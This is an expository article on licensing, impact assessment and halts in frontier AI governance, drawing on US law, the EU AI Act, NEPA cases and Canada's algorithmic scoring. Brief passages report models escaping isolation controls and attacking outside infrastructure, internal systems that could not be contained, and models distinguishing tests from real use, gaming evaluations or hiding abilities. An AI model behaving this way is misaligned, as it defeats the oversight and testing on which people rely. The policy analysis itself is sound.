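# Licensing, impact assessment and halts in the governance of high-risk AI development

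## What licenses, impact assessments and halts are

Licensing, impact assessment and halts are ways for a government to control a dangerous activity before it does damage. A license is official permission to do something that is otherwise illegal, which the authority grants on conditions and can revoke. An impact assessment is a written study of a project's likely effects and ways to reduce them, which the law requires before anyone decides on the project. A halt is a stop to the activity, either ordered by a government or chosen by a company. Governments license medicines and nuclear reactors and require impact assessments for dams and roads. Since about 2023, lawyers, researchers and legislators have argued over whether to use the same tools on frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Only a few companies build these, including OpenAI, Anthropic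 and Google DeepMind.

People disagree about whether to stop AI development wherever developers cannot show that it is safe, or to continue and reduce the risk along the way. In *Stop!*, Ralston (2026) asks for clear evidence of safety before anyone builds AI that rapidly improves itself. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the company Mechanize, Decker (2026) argues that developers can lower the risk by spending more on monitoring and by delaying when a situation looks dangerous. These delays are also halts, but they are short and chosen by the developer.

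### The harms in question

In biological misuse, a model helps someone without expert training make a weapon. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by more than 100 independent experts, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices in this way. It is hard to assess how much the difficulty of getting materials still holds novices back. The evidence for cyber misuse is firmer. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations.

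Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The same review, which covers evidence up to December 2025, concluded that the systems of that time could not yet operate this way. Ralston recounts that by November 2026 several frontier developers had reported models that got round the controls meant to isolate them and successfully attacked outside infrastructure. Such episodes are much smaller than a full loss of control, which cannot be reversed, but they are failures of the same kind.

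### The tools, and some others that resemble them

Under a licensing system, an activity is unlawful until the applicant has proven otherwise, as the legal scholars Malgieri and Pasquale put it in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2023). A duty to register is weaker, since the company only has to give notice and nobody can refuse the registration.

An impact assessment provides information, and an official who reads an alarming one may still approve the project unless another rule ties the decision to the findings. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes such a rule for frontier models. The developer would carry out what the paper calls a risk assessment, testing for dangerous capabilities and for whether people can control the model. The results would determine whether the developer releases the model freely, releases it with safeguards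 or does not release it at all. This assessment is narrower than the impact assessments used for construction projects, which can also cover effects on a neighborhood or a river.

In a safety case, the developer claims that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting and argues for that claim with evidence. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method to the British nuclear industry, which formally adopted it in 1965. In their account, a proper safety case starts with the first design decisions and continues until engineers retire the system. The argument that an aircraft is safe to fly, for example, rests on choices its engineers made throughout development, and test flights without a crash are only part of it. They object that safety cases for AI mostly come at the end, when a developer tests a finished model, finds nothing alarming and concludes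 that release is safe. A regulator could base a license on a safety case, but companies can also write one purely for their own use.

Liability, disclosure and voluntary standards often appear in the same proposals but have different functions. Liability makes a company pay for damage it causes. Disclosure requires a company to tell a regulator or the public what it is building and what its tests found, but lets the company decide whether to proceed. Voluntary standards are practices an industry agrees on, such as a routine for testing models. Regulators cannot enforce them until a law refers to them, but *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that courts tend to treat a failure to follow them as evidence of carelessness. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models. The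 *International AI Safety Report 2026* still described risk management in the field as largely voluntary.

Mitigation is the general word for safeguards that lower a risk while the activity continues. In AI it usually means layering safeguards across training, deployment and monitoring afterwards, so that one failure does not undo the rest. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth.

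### Where each tool acts in the life of a model

A frontier model takes months to build, and a regulator can intervene in different ways at each step. During planning, the developer secures chips and data and decides how large the training run will be. At this stage a regulator could require a license for the data center, an assessment of what the model will probably be able to do, or permission to begin. The developer has to allocate computing power in advance, so it knows the rough size of the run before it starts, and European law relies on this. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer should estimate the training computation beforehand and, if the estimate reaches a legal threshold, notify the Commission within two weeks. This requirement is only to disclose, so the developer can go ahead without waiting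 for an answer.

Training has two parts. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips run for weeks or months while the model learns general patterns from a vast body of text, images or audio. In post-training, the developer alternates between refining the model, for instance by rewarding good answers, and testing it. Because a thief can steal a model long before its release, a regulator could attach security conditions to a training license. A halt could interrupt the training run. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that dangerous properties, if they arise, are likely to arise during training, when they are also hardest to identify. Partly for that reason, they want the law to cover the large developer as a whole, including its procedures and security, and to put less weight on the features of any single model.

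Testing supplies much of the evidence for an assessment or a safety case, but a model's performance in tests before deployment does not reliably predict how it will behave in real use. It has also become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed.

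A company may use a model internally before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organization that developed it. Internal versions often run with fewer safeguards, and they can have permissions that no customer gets, such as changing experimental code or launching new training runs. Users, journalists and rival firms, who notice problems with public products, have no access to these versions. A license that covered only sales would not cover internal deployment. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), it is still an open question whether the European Union's AI Act does.

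Release makes the model available to outsiders, either through an online service that the company runs or as a download. Approval at this point is most like the approval of a medicine. Revoking the license later would achieve little if people have already downloaded the model, because nobody can recall those copies, whereas the company can shut down an online service.

Developers keep changing their models after release, through further training, new tools and access to new data. The European Commission treats everything the original developer does after the start of the large pre-training run as part of the life of one model. It expects the developer of a model with systemic risk (the law's term for large-scale dangers from the most advanced models) to keep assessing and reducing that risk throughout the model's life. A licensing authority would have to decide which changes need a fresh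 approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns against relying on a neat sequence of stages, because the properties that create risk do not stay within one of them. A licensing scheme with a single checkpoint will therefore miss some risks, wherever the checkpoint is placed. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, sketches a scheme with several checkpoints, in which Microsoft would hold a license for its data centers and OpenAI would apply for one license to train a model there and another to release it.

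### What a halt stops, and for how long

A halt to release keeps a model from the public but lets the company go on using it. This guards against misuse by outsiders but does little about loss of control, because the model is still running, often with wider permissions than a released model would have, and may be helping to build its successor. A halt to internal use addresses that risk, but the model still exists and someone could steal it. A halt to training prevents new models but leaves existing ones in service. Its effect depends on what counts as training. Recent capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, so a halt that covered only large pre-training runs would let capabilities keep rising.

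Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI companies, are now debating these options. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a story for the news outlet Axios, drew on more than two dozen sources. A summary of that story, *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026), lists the options under discussion: keep future frontier models for internal use, offer narrower products with limited outside access, or stop training more powerful models. Only the last is a halt to development. Mills's sources also said that some of the internal systems had proved impossible to contain or control even during testing. If they are right, keeping such models for internal use would leave the most serious problem unsolved.

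A pause ends on a set date or once some condition holds, whereas a ban has no set end. But a pause "until the systems are safe" will last indefinitely if nobody can prove that they are. People also switch between the two in debate. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports an exchange in which Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in frontier training and the entrepreneur Max Hodak described a training ban as "an exhaustive surveillance state". Hodak's objection would also apply to a pause while it lasted, because someone would have to check compliance.

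### Rules before harm, rules after harm, and who must prove what

Lawyers call rules that apply before an activity begins *ex ante* and rules that govern its results *ex post*. The AI Now Institute's glossary entry *Ex post* compares AI products with medicines, which are subject to both. A company needs approval before it sells a drug, and it may owe compensation if the drug later injures people. Penalties fall between the two, because a regulator can fine a company for ignoring a safety rule even if nobody has been harmed.

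The burden of proof is the duty to supply the evidence, and whoever carries it loses when the evidence is inconclusive. The applicant carries it under a license, while under liability the injured person does, and has to connect the developer's actions to the model's behavior and that behavior to the injury. If an AI system helps a thief steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Ordinary negligence law also requires the victim to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability removes that requirement, but the victim must still show what caused the injury.

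Legislators can shift the burden to developers without creating a license. A Rhode Island bill that law professor Gabriel Weil helped design would make a developer liable when its AI system does something that would be a legal wrong if a human did it, provided that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. The victim would not have to identify a precaution that the developer had neglected. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), a model law for US states, would specify factors to consider in deciding whether a frontier model is defective, because older product law has left injured people without reliable remedies. European law presumes that a model above the computation threshold carries systemic risk unless its developer produces convincing evidence to the contrary. The European Commission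 does not accept the developer's safeguards as a reason to lift that classification.

Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, prefers liability to approval because experts disagree so widely about how dangerous AI is. An approval system needs regulators who can judge in advance which risks are acceptable, whereas courts deal with injuries that have already happened. Approval also gives a company little reason to keep improving safety once it has the permit. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, as van der Merwe and colleagues note, so the threat of damages gives it no financial reason to guard against a catastrophe whose damages would far exceed its assets. They conclude that liability is a useful supplement to advance rules but a poor substitute for them, which seems right for harms this large. Malgieri and Pasquale add that late intervention can itself do harm. When Italy's data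 protection authority acted against the companion chatbot Replika in 2023, many people had already come to depend on it, and users suffered distress.

Evidence about the danger of frontier models is usually inconclusive, so the outcome depends mostly on who has the burden of proof. Many training runs will not start if developers must first prove them safe, while a government that must prove danger before it can stop a run will seldom stop any. The precautionary principle, a family of rules under which lack of proof of harm is no reason to delay protection, favors putting the burden on developers.

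### The kinds of evidence

Four different kinds of evidence bear on whether these tools would work. Designs for agencies and licensing schemes show what powers and staff a regulator would need, though a coherent design can still fail in practice. Field studies of impact assessments show what officials and companies did with the finished documents. Other industries offer decades of outcomes from licenses and moratoria, but it is unclear how far the comparison with AI holds. Researchers can also test whether a proposed stopping point separates dangerous systems from harmless ones by measuring models and the computation used to train them.

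Comparing companies' conduct with their earlier promises is the best way to judge how voluntary commitments fare under competition. The conduct of governments that already review models shows how approval works in practice. Statutes and bills establish who has, or would have, the power to refuse approval or stop development, but not whether anyone will use it. Formal arguments show which assumptions favor stopping and which favor continuing, without settling which are true. Feasibility studies examine whether inspectors could detect a forbidden training run. Surveys record what experts expect and what the public would accept, which is good evidence about politics but rather weak evidence about the size of the risk.

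## How a license to develop advanced AI would work

In the spring of 2023, two witnesses asked the US Senate to license advanced AI. Jason Matheny, head of the research institute RAND, wanted a licensing regime and guarantees of security before anyone deployed a powerful model. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, backed licensing requirements like those in other high-risk industries. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licenses that would depend on risk management, testing before release and the reporting of harmful incidents. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) cites all three proposals and adds a procedure they lacked for following a single model from the first plans to the possible revocation of its license.

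This design and the others discussed here have not been put into practice. Studying them can show whether the parts of a licensing regime fit together and where a necessary method is missing, but not how long approvals would take, how often an agency would refuse a license, or how companies would try to evade the rules.

### What the license could cover

Anderljung and colleagues would require developers to meet a set of safety standards to get a license for release, and to keep meeting them to retain it. They doubt that licensing release is enough for models that could cause large-scale harm, because such models could be stolen or used internally before release. Companies may never sell some models, preferring to use them to develop intellectual property that they can sell.

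They therefore suggest adding a development license. Before a training run, the company would have to protect the model against theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks of the run. A few American rules already work this way. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone tests them, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections. The weakness of a development license is that the official has to decide before there is a model to test, based on a forecast of what the model will be able to do and on the company's precautions.

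Either license could attach to the company instead of the activity. A company license would cover everything the firm does with its models, including internal deployment, and it fits Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument for regulating large developers as a whole. But a careful company can still train a dangerous model, and a company license gives the regulator no obvious point at which to examine that model. Salvador would require approval for the model itself but not for the products that other firms build on it, because a thief who has the model does not need the products. This approach still needs a rule for which later changes to the model require new approval.

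Large chip clusters are the easiest of these to find. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that only companies that submit to oversight be allowed to gather the chips needed for a frontier training run. Salvador proposes rating data centers by security and allowing weakly protected sites to train only less capable models. High security standards would be hard to meet. RAND defines five levels of security, and according to Belfield, no AI company in 2024 met the third, at which a developer can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

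A cluster license controls who has the chips but not what they do with them. It would also be much less effective if developers learned to spread training over many small sites or to get the same results with far less computation. Belfield concedes that the approach depends on neither happening.

### From notice to permission

Belfield sets out how a government could introduce licensing in stages. At first, companies would notify the government of planned frontier training runs. Later, they would have to submit a risk assessment, perhaps as a safety case, covering the capabilities and risks they expect, their information security and their testing plans. Outside assessors could comment on the assessment or carry it out themselves. In the last stage, a regulator would approve each run beforehand, as regulators do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments, and would refuse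 any run whose risks it could not confirm to be low.

Other duties would tighten at the same time. Companies that now share their own test results would later have to allow independent testing, and eventually the regulator would decide whether they could release their systems. Owners of large data centers would first report that the centers exist, then report how they use them, and later undergo inspections.

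This route would let an agency learn the work before it had to refuse anyone, but its timing is a weak point. Belfield ties each step to rising capability and risk but names no measurement that would trigger the next one, so a government could stay at the notification stage indefinitely. Anderljung and colleagues similarly do not say how much evidence would be enough to justify licensing. They think it is justified only where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate, and in 2023 they thought it could be too heavy a burden for the models of the time.

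### One model's path through approval

Salvador models the procedure on the US aviation regulator's process for approving new aircraft designs. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration, inside the Department of Energy, would run it. Suppose a company brings this agency a plan for a model called Heron.

The company begins with informal talks and then reports how much computation it plans to use. Salvador sets the threshold at 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training. The figure comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and no known model had passed it when Salvador wrote. Heron will use three times as much, so it enters the full process. A smaller project would normally leave the process at this point, but the agency could keep it in if its design were unusual.

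Next the company applies for permission to train. A board of agency officials and independent machine-learning experts reads the application, which describes Heron's design, training data, intended release, schedule, safety measures and data center security. In the application, the company must also predict, within a stated margin, how well Heron will perform at each checkpoint, an intermediate copy of the model saved during training. The board is unlikely to let training start if it cannot verify that the reasoning behind these predictions is sound. The predictions also determine how strong the safeguards have to be, so a company that overestimates performance pays for security it does not need, while underestimating performance risks an interruption later.

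Once the board approves, training begins. At each checkpoint the company tests Heron and compares the results with the forecast. If Heron does better than expected, the company has to revise its later forecasts, and the agency can demand tighter security. If Heron already equaled the best existing models a third of the way through training, with much more improvement to come, the board could stop the run. Under Salvador's license, the power to halt training therefore depends as much on whether results exceed the forecast as on whether the model is dangerous.

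While Heron trains, the agency and the company write the documents that will determine whether it can be released. The agency leads on a list of requirements, called the certification basis, and the company leads on a plan of tests to show that Heron meets them. Some requirements would be standard and others specific to Heron. If the checkpoints show that it can navigate the internet unaided, the agency might require it to respect the files that list which pages of a website automated visitors should leave alone. The requirements also depend on the intended use. A model for a company's own trusted staff would face fewer requirements about bias than a public chatbot.

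After training, the company runs the tests and tries to draw out the worst behavior that users could produce. If no single test can show whether a requirement is met, the company writes a small safety case, which divides the requirement into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The agency has complete access to Heron, including its internal workings. It repeats a sample of the company's tests, preferably without saying which, and can add private tests. Suppose Heron passes the misuse tests at first but fails them once customers can retrain it. The company can offer more evidence, change the model and repeat much of the testing, or withdraw the retraining feature and apply for a narrower release. Salvador thinks a company may prefer the last option.

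If Heron passes, the agency issues a deployment card that lists the permitted uses and makes every other use illegal. The card can also require outside monitoring and a procedure for emergency shutdown. The company and the agency retest Heron periodically with the newest techniques, the company reports incidents, and inspectors visit, but the approval does not need regular renewal. The agency can fine the company for violations, or suspend or revoke the approval.

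In Salvador's process, Heron stays off the market until the company has shown that it meets every requirement. The example rules from Anderljung and colleagues would allow release if testers found no severe risk but remained notably uncertain. The rules would then limit who may receive the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which amount to the model itself) and require close monitoring for perhaps twelve months. Since the evidence is usually inconclusive, the choice between these two approaches could decide most cases. If an assessment found a severe risk that safeguards could not reliably reduce, Anderljung and colleagues would forbid deployment and have the developer consider deleting the model.

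The largest gap in Salvador's design is the certification basis, because the paper proposes no list of requirements. Salvador admits that writing a complete list and proving that a model satisfies it both need much more research. Aviation has detailed requirements because engineers have decades of accidents to learn from. For AI, the agency would have to list the ways a model could cause harm, and it could miss harms that nobody has foreseen or that arise from several small failures together. Proving that a model meets the requirements is even harder when the model can tell a test from real use.

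### Whether American courts would allow it

In the United States, a developer could challenge a license requirement as a restriction on free speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that a carefully written license would probably survive such a challenge. They start from a 1990s case in which Bernstein objected to needing a government license to publish an encryption program he had written as academic work. A federal district court accepted that software could be speech, but an appeals court declined to extend this to object code, the form that only machines read. The decision does not bind other courts.

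Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but probably does not protect a model's weights. They expect courts to treat text that a person produces with a model as that person's speech, and not to give the model speech rights of its own. The Supreme Court had not ruled on any of these questions when they wrote.

Even if the First Amendment applies, some restrictions on speech are easier to defend than others. When the government forbids a publication outright, courts presume that the order is unlawful, and the government has to prove that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". It failed this test in 1971 when it tried to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers. Courts are less strict with licenses, which can stand if the standards for approval are clear,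 the agency decides promptly, the applicant can go to court and the government has to justify a refusal. Mark and Scher think an outright moratorium on AI development would come dangerously close to triggering the stricter test. A license may therefore be easier to defend under American law than a halt.

The duty to justify refusals is hard to reconcile with the usual rule that the applicant bears the burden of proof. Congress could still require developers to submit evidence of safety. But an agency that refused Heron a license because the evidence was inconclusive might have to defend the refusal in court with little evidence to support it. The agency would not have this duty if the court decided that the scheme was content-neutral and regulated only the time, place and manner of speech.

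Whether a rule is content-neutral also determines how strong the government's reasons for it must be. A test of whether a model gives instructions for a biological weapon examines what the text says, so a court could well call it a restriction on content. The rule would then have to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) as a helpful precedent. In that case, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, and the government did not have to show that the groups involved were about to attack the United States. They think the same reasoning would cover biological weapons, but that some courts might find the risk of losing control of AI too abstract.

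Neutral rules need only a substantial connection to an important interest. Courts have upheld several restrictions on software because of what it does, including limits on code that helps people make untraceable guns.

Congress would also have to authorize licensing explicitly. Under the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress before it decides matters of great economic and political importance, so no existing department could create a licensing regime under its general powers. Mark and Scher think the largest legal obstacle is the procedure agencies must follow to make rules, which may be too slow for AI. They see little danger from the constitutional right to due process, as long as the law specifies what entitlement a developer has to build a model and when it begins.

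### Objections and replies

The first doubt is whether government has enough experts to run a licensing system. Salvador quotes Guha and colleagues, who point out in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that a licensing agency must develop criteria for granting and revoking licenses, often in advance. That requires experts, and only about 5% of people with AI doctorates work in government. By comparison, the US aviation regulator has more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors and other specialists for certification alone.

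Salvador replies that the agency would review few models at once, that academics could help with particular cases, and that the agency would build up its own collection of tests. It could also use automated tests from developers it trusts. Reviewing few models at once helps with staffing, but it does not make any one case easier. Using developers' tests would make the agency depend on the companies it is supposed to check.

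Some writers would give the work to private regulators, which governments would oversee and developers would have to pay. Salvador doubts that a handful of projects a year could support a competitive market for such regulators, or that developers could safely share their models with them.

This kind of dependence can lead to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. Anderljung and colleagues warn that capture is more likely when the agency knows less than the companies do. They suggest making officials wait before taking industry jobs, rotating staff, and involving independent experts and a wide range of interest groups in rulemaking. These precautions are sensible, but nobody has tried them at an AI licensing agency. The idea's origins also give some reason for suspicion, since OpenAI's chief executive was among those asking for licenses, and employees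 of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft were among the coauthors of Anderljung's paper.

Guha and colleagues also expect licensing to concentrate development in large organizations. Salvador considers this easy to solve, since only very rich companies can afford frontier training and the government could subsidize the few newcomers, as Anderljung and colleagues also recommend. This reply is sound while small firms are far from being able to afford training at the threshold, but Salvador's own figures suggest that this will not last. The computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, and the computation that a dollar buys doubled about every two years. Together, these trends cut the cost of a given capability by about three quarters each year. Training a model with the capabilities implied by the threshold cost more than $150 million in 2024, and Salvador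 cites a projection that the cost will fall to $1 million by 2028 and below $100,000 before 2030.

If the agency kept the threshold fixed, more and more small firms could afford a training run that crossed it. Other firms could build equally capable models with too little computation to need a license. Raising the threshold would relieve small firms but exempt more of these capable models from licensing, and lowering it would do the reverse. Salvador suggests tiers, with simple reporting for smaller models and full approval for the largest, but accepts that the problem remains open. The barrier for small firms is therefore a more serious objection than Salvador allows.

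Open-weight models pose another problem for licensing. Anyone can download and alter them, so revoking a license after release comes too late, and the first decision has to be right. Anderljung and colleagues would have developers withhold the weights until open release appears sufficiently safe. Salvador would have testers try whatever methods users will have, which for an open model includes retraining it to remove its safeguards. Many capable models would probably fail these tests. In that case, licensing would in practice ban the open release of the strongest models, and people who value open models for research and competition have reason to object to that. A national license also can't control weights that a developer abroad publishes.

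Companies might also cheat. Salvador cites Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that cut emissions only during laboratory tests. Regulators found out in 2015, when an employee defied instructions and told them. A developer could show the agency one model and deploy another, or hide a model's abilities behind a password. It could also copy Heron on the day training ended and use it internally before it was approved. Salvador considers secret deployment one of the hardest problems and relies largely on whistleblower protections to address it.

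Salvador is less worried about secret training runs because they need so many chips. This was partly because Biden's executive order required owners of large computing clusters to report them. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so a licensing law would have to restore the requirement.

The last objection is delay. Anderljung and colleagues fear that premature rules would become fixed while the technology is still immature and could burden safety research. To save time, Salvador would have the agency and the company plan the tests while the model trains, and expects reviews to get faster as both gain experience. The US drug regulator's median review time did fall from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. But Salvador also wrote that no AI company's lead had ever lasted longer than a year, so even an 11-month review could use up most of a company's lead.

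## Impact assessments: how they work and what studies of them found

Impact assessments are a lighter requirement than licenses. Most laws that require them follow the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed at the start of 1970. Before a federal agency builds, funds or approves a project that would significantly affect the environment, it has to write an environmental impact statement. The statement describes the project's likely effects, the harm that would be unavoidable if it went ahead, and the alternatives. NEPA's main limitation is that an agency can still go ahead with a harmful project once it has properly assessed the effects. Later proposals for AI copied this limitation along with much of the procedure.

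### Why an assessment cannot stop a project by itself

In 1978 a company asked the US Forest Service for a permit to build a ski resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in a national forest in Washington State. The Forest Service wrote an impact statement of almost 150 pages, which compared five levels of development and predicted the effects on air, water and 75 species of wildlife. The main concern was a herd of mule deer that wintered in the Methow Valley below. State officials thought the herd could shrink by more than half, while the Forest Service estimated a loss of about 15%. The Forest Service published both estimates and recommended a resort for 8,200 skiers. Many of the measures to protect the deer, such as zoning rules to limit building on their winter range, were the responsibility of the state and county, and had not yet been worked out in detail.

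Local groups sued, and an appeals court ruled that the Forest Service needed a full plan for reducing the damage before it could issue the permit. The US Supreme Court unanimously overturned that ruling in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), writing that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed — rather than unwise — agency action". The act required the Forest Service to discuss ways of protecting the deer but not to adopt any of them. Once it had studied the effects properly, it could lawfully have approved the resort even if it expected to lose the entire herd.

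Lawyers call this a procedural duty because it governs how an agency reaches a decision, whereas a substantive duty limits what the agency may decide. The Court's example of a substantive duty was the Endangered Species Act, under which federal agencies must ensure that the projects they approve are not likely to threaten the survival of an endangered species. If the resort had threatened one, the act could have blocked it no matter how good the impact statement was.

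A procedural duty can still change decisions. The agency learns of problems before it has committed money, and publication gives opponents and other officials a chance to respond. In the Methow Valley, the county learned from the impact statement about a possible building boom that only the county could control. The Court thought NEPA's procedures were almost certain to affect what agencies decide, though it did not try to measure the effect. The resort project stalled for financial and logistical reasons and ended in 1995, according to HistoryLink, an online encyclopedia of Washington State history, so the impact statement was not the reason the resort never opened.

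The procedure also gives opponents grounds to sue. If a court finds a statement inadequate, the agency may have to redo it while the project waits. Driggs, Thomas and Granier blame NEPA delays and lawsuits for holding up production at an Alaskan gold mine for 17 years, in *Kavanaugh Urges NEPA Course Correction. Courts Should Listen*. Two of the three were lawyers for a mining association, and they chose an extreme case. The Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* complains more broadly that some lower courts turned a purely procedural duty into a powerful way to defeat projects, even though the Supreme Court has never ruled in favor of a NEPA challenge.

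Typical delays are shorter. The White House Council on Environmental Quality, which oversees the process, found in 2020 that statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took an average of four and a half years. Final statements from roughly the same period averaged more than 600 pages. In 2023 Congress set a normal limit of two years and 150 pages. The averages overstate how long the analysis takes, because other events can hold up a statement. The Forest Service circulated its draft on Sandy Butte in 1982 but held back the final version until 1984, while Congress considered making the mountain a protected wilderness. The averages also don't show whether longer statements led to better decisions.

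NEPA had held up projects mostly through lawsuits, and in 2025 the Supreme Court made it harder to delay them this way. A lower court had faulted federal regulators for approving a railway in Utah's Uinta Basin without studying the effects of other projects elsewhere along the line. The justices ruled 8–0 that courts must give agencies substantial deference and that regulators need not consider projects separate from the railway in time or place, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. Justice Brett Kavanaugh described NEPA as "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock", as quoted in E&E News's *Supreme Court sets tighter limits on NEPA reviews*. Even a flawed impact statement does not always cancel a project's approval, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*.

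### Assessments for AI

In 2018 the AI Now Institute proposed a similar procedure for software that public agencies use to make decisions about people. Before acquiring a system, an agency would publish its own study of the likely effects and invite comments. Outside researchers could examine the system over time, and people could challenge an inadequate assessment. The proposal relied on publicity and outside pressure, as NEPA does.

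Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act requires fundamental-rights impact assessments from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first using a high-risk system, they must describe whom it will affect, how it could harm those people, how staff will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must then notify a regulator of the results but do not need its approval. The requirement was due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed it to December 2, 2027.

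The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Companies that sign it examine at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They define in advance how much risk they will accept and promise not to proceed with a model that exceeds this level. This promise is much closer to a stopping rule than anything in Article 27, but each company sets its own limit.

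The international standard ISO/IEC 42005, also from 2025, gives organizations general guidance on when to assess an AI system and what to record. It does not set a level of harm at which an organization has to stop.

### Canada's scoring, worked through

According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Canada has the most developed system of this kind, and federal departments have had to use it since April 2019. Under Government of Canada guidance (2025), it covers any system that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client. A department fills in an online questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into service. It publishes the final results.

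As of May 2026, the tool has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about data are worth up to 55 points, and questions about the impact on people and the environment up to 52. The rest concern the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision. The points from all 65 questions add up to the raw impact score. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risks, such as consulting the people affected or keeping a record of each decision.

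Suppose a department wants software that recommends whether to approve applications for a disability benefit, and the department's answers give a raw impact score of 95, or 56% of the maximum. The assessment tool has four levels, with boundaries at roughly a quarter, a half and three quarters of the maximum, so the system is at Level III, high impact.

The department then scores its safeguards. If they earn at least 80% of the available mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% from the raw score; otherwise it deducts nothing. For example, if the safeguards earn 60 points, or 78%, the score stays at 95 and the system stays at Level III. Two more points would bring the safeguards above 80% and reduce the score to about 81, or 48% of the maximum, which would place the same system at Level II, moderate impact.

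At higher levels, the department must put the system through more demanding peer review and involve people more in the system's decisions. At every level, it must, among other duties, get legal advice before development, monitor results and give clients a way to challenge decisions. In the directive's original version, a Level IV system could not operate without the approval of the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

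Systems at Level I have almost no extra duties. The Government of Canada's published *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* include a system for managing officers' workload on employment insurance claims. Under an earlier version of the assessment tool, the system had a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, which was too low to earn a deduction. At Level I, it needed neither peer review nor a public notice. The results illustrate how the scoring works in a real case, but they don't measure whether the system treated claimants fairly.

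If a department does not know the answer to a question in the tool, it has to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, since the department gets no credit for something it cannot confirm, but it also means that not knowing about a danger lowers the risk score. A department that has hardly studied its system could therefore get a lower impact level than one that has looked carefully and found problems.

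Scores are also hard to compare over time, because a falling average could mean that systems have become safer or only that the questions have changed. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's tool had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions. According to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, the team in charge of the tool calls it a work in progress and has also changed the scoring.

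### New York City's audits of hiring software

The most detailed field evidence comes from New York City's Local Law 144. Since July 2023, employers in the city may not use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the audit and tell applicants that they use such a tool. The audits cover only race and sex, so they are much narrower than an environmental impact statement.

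An auditor calculates how often the tool selects people from each group. If it advances 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants, the impact ratio for women is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking the city's law, although the result might help someone sue under federal discrimination law.

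For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students, acting as job seekers, searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask about anything the search had missed. In total, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

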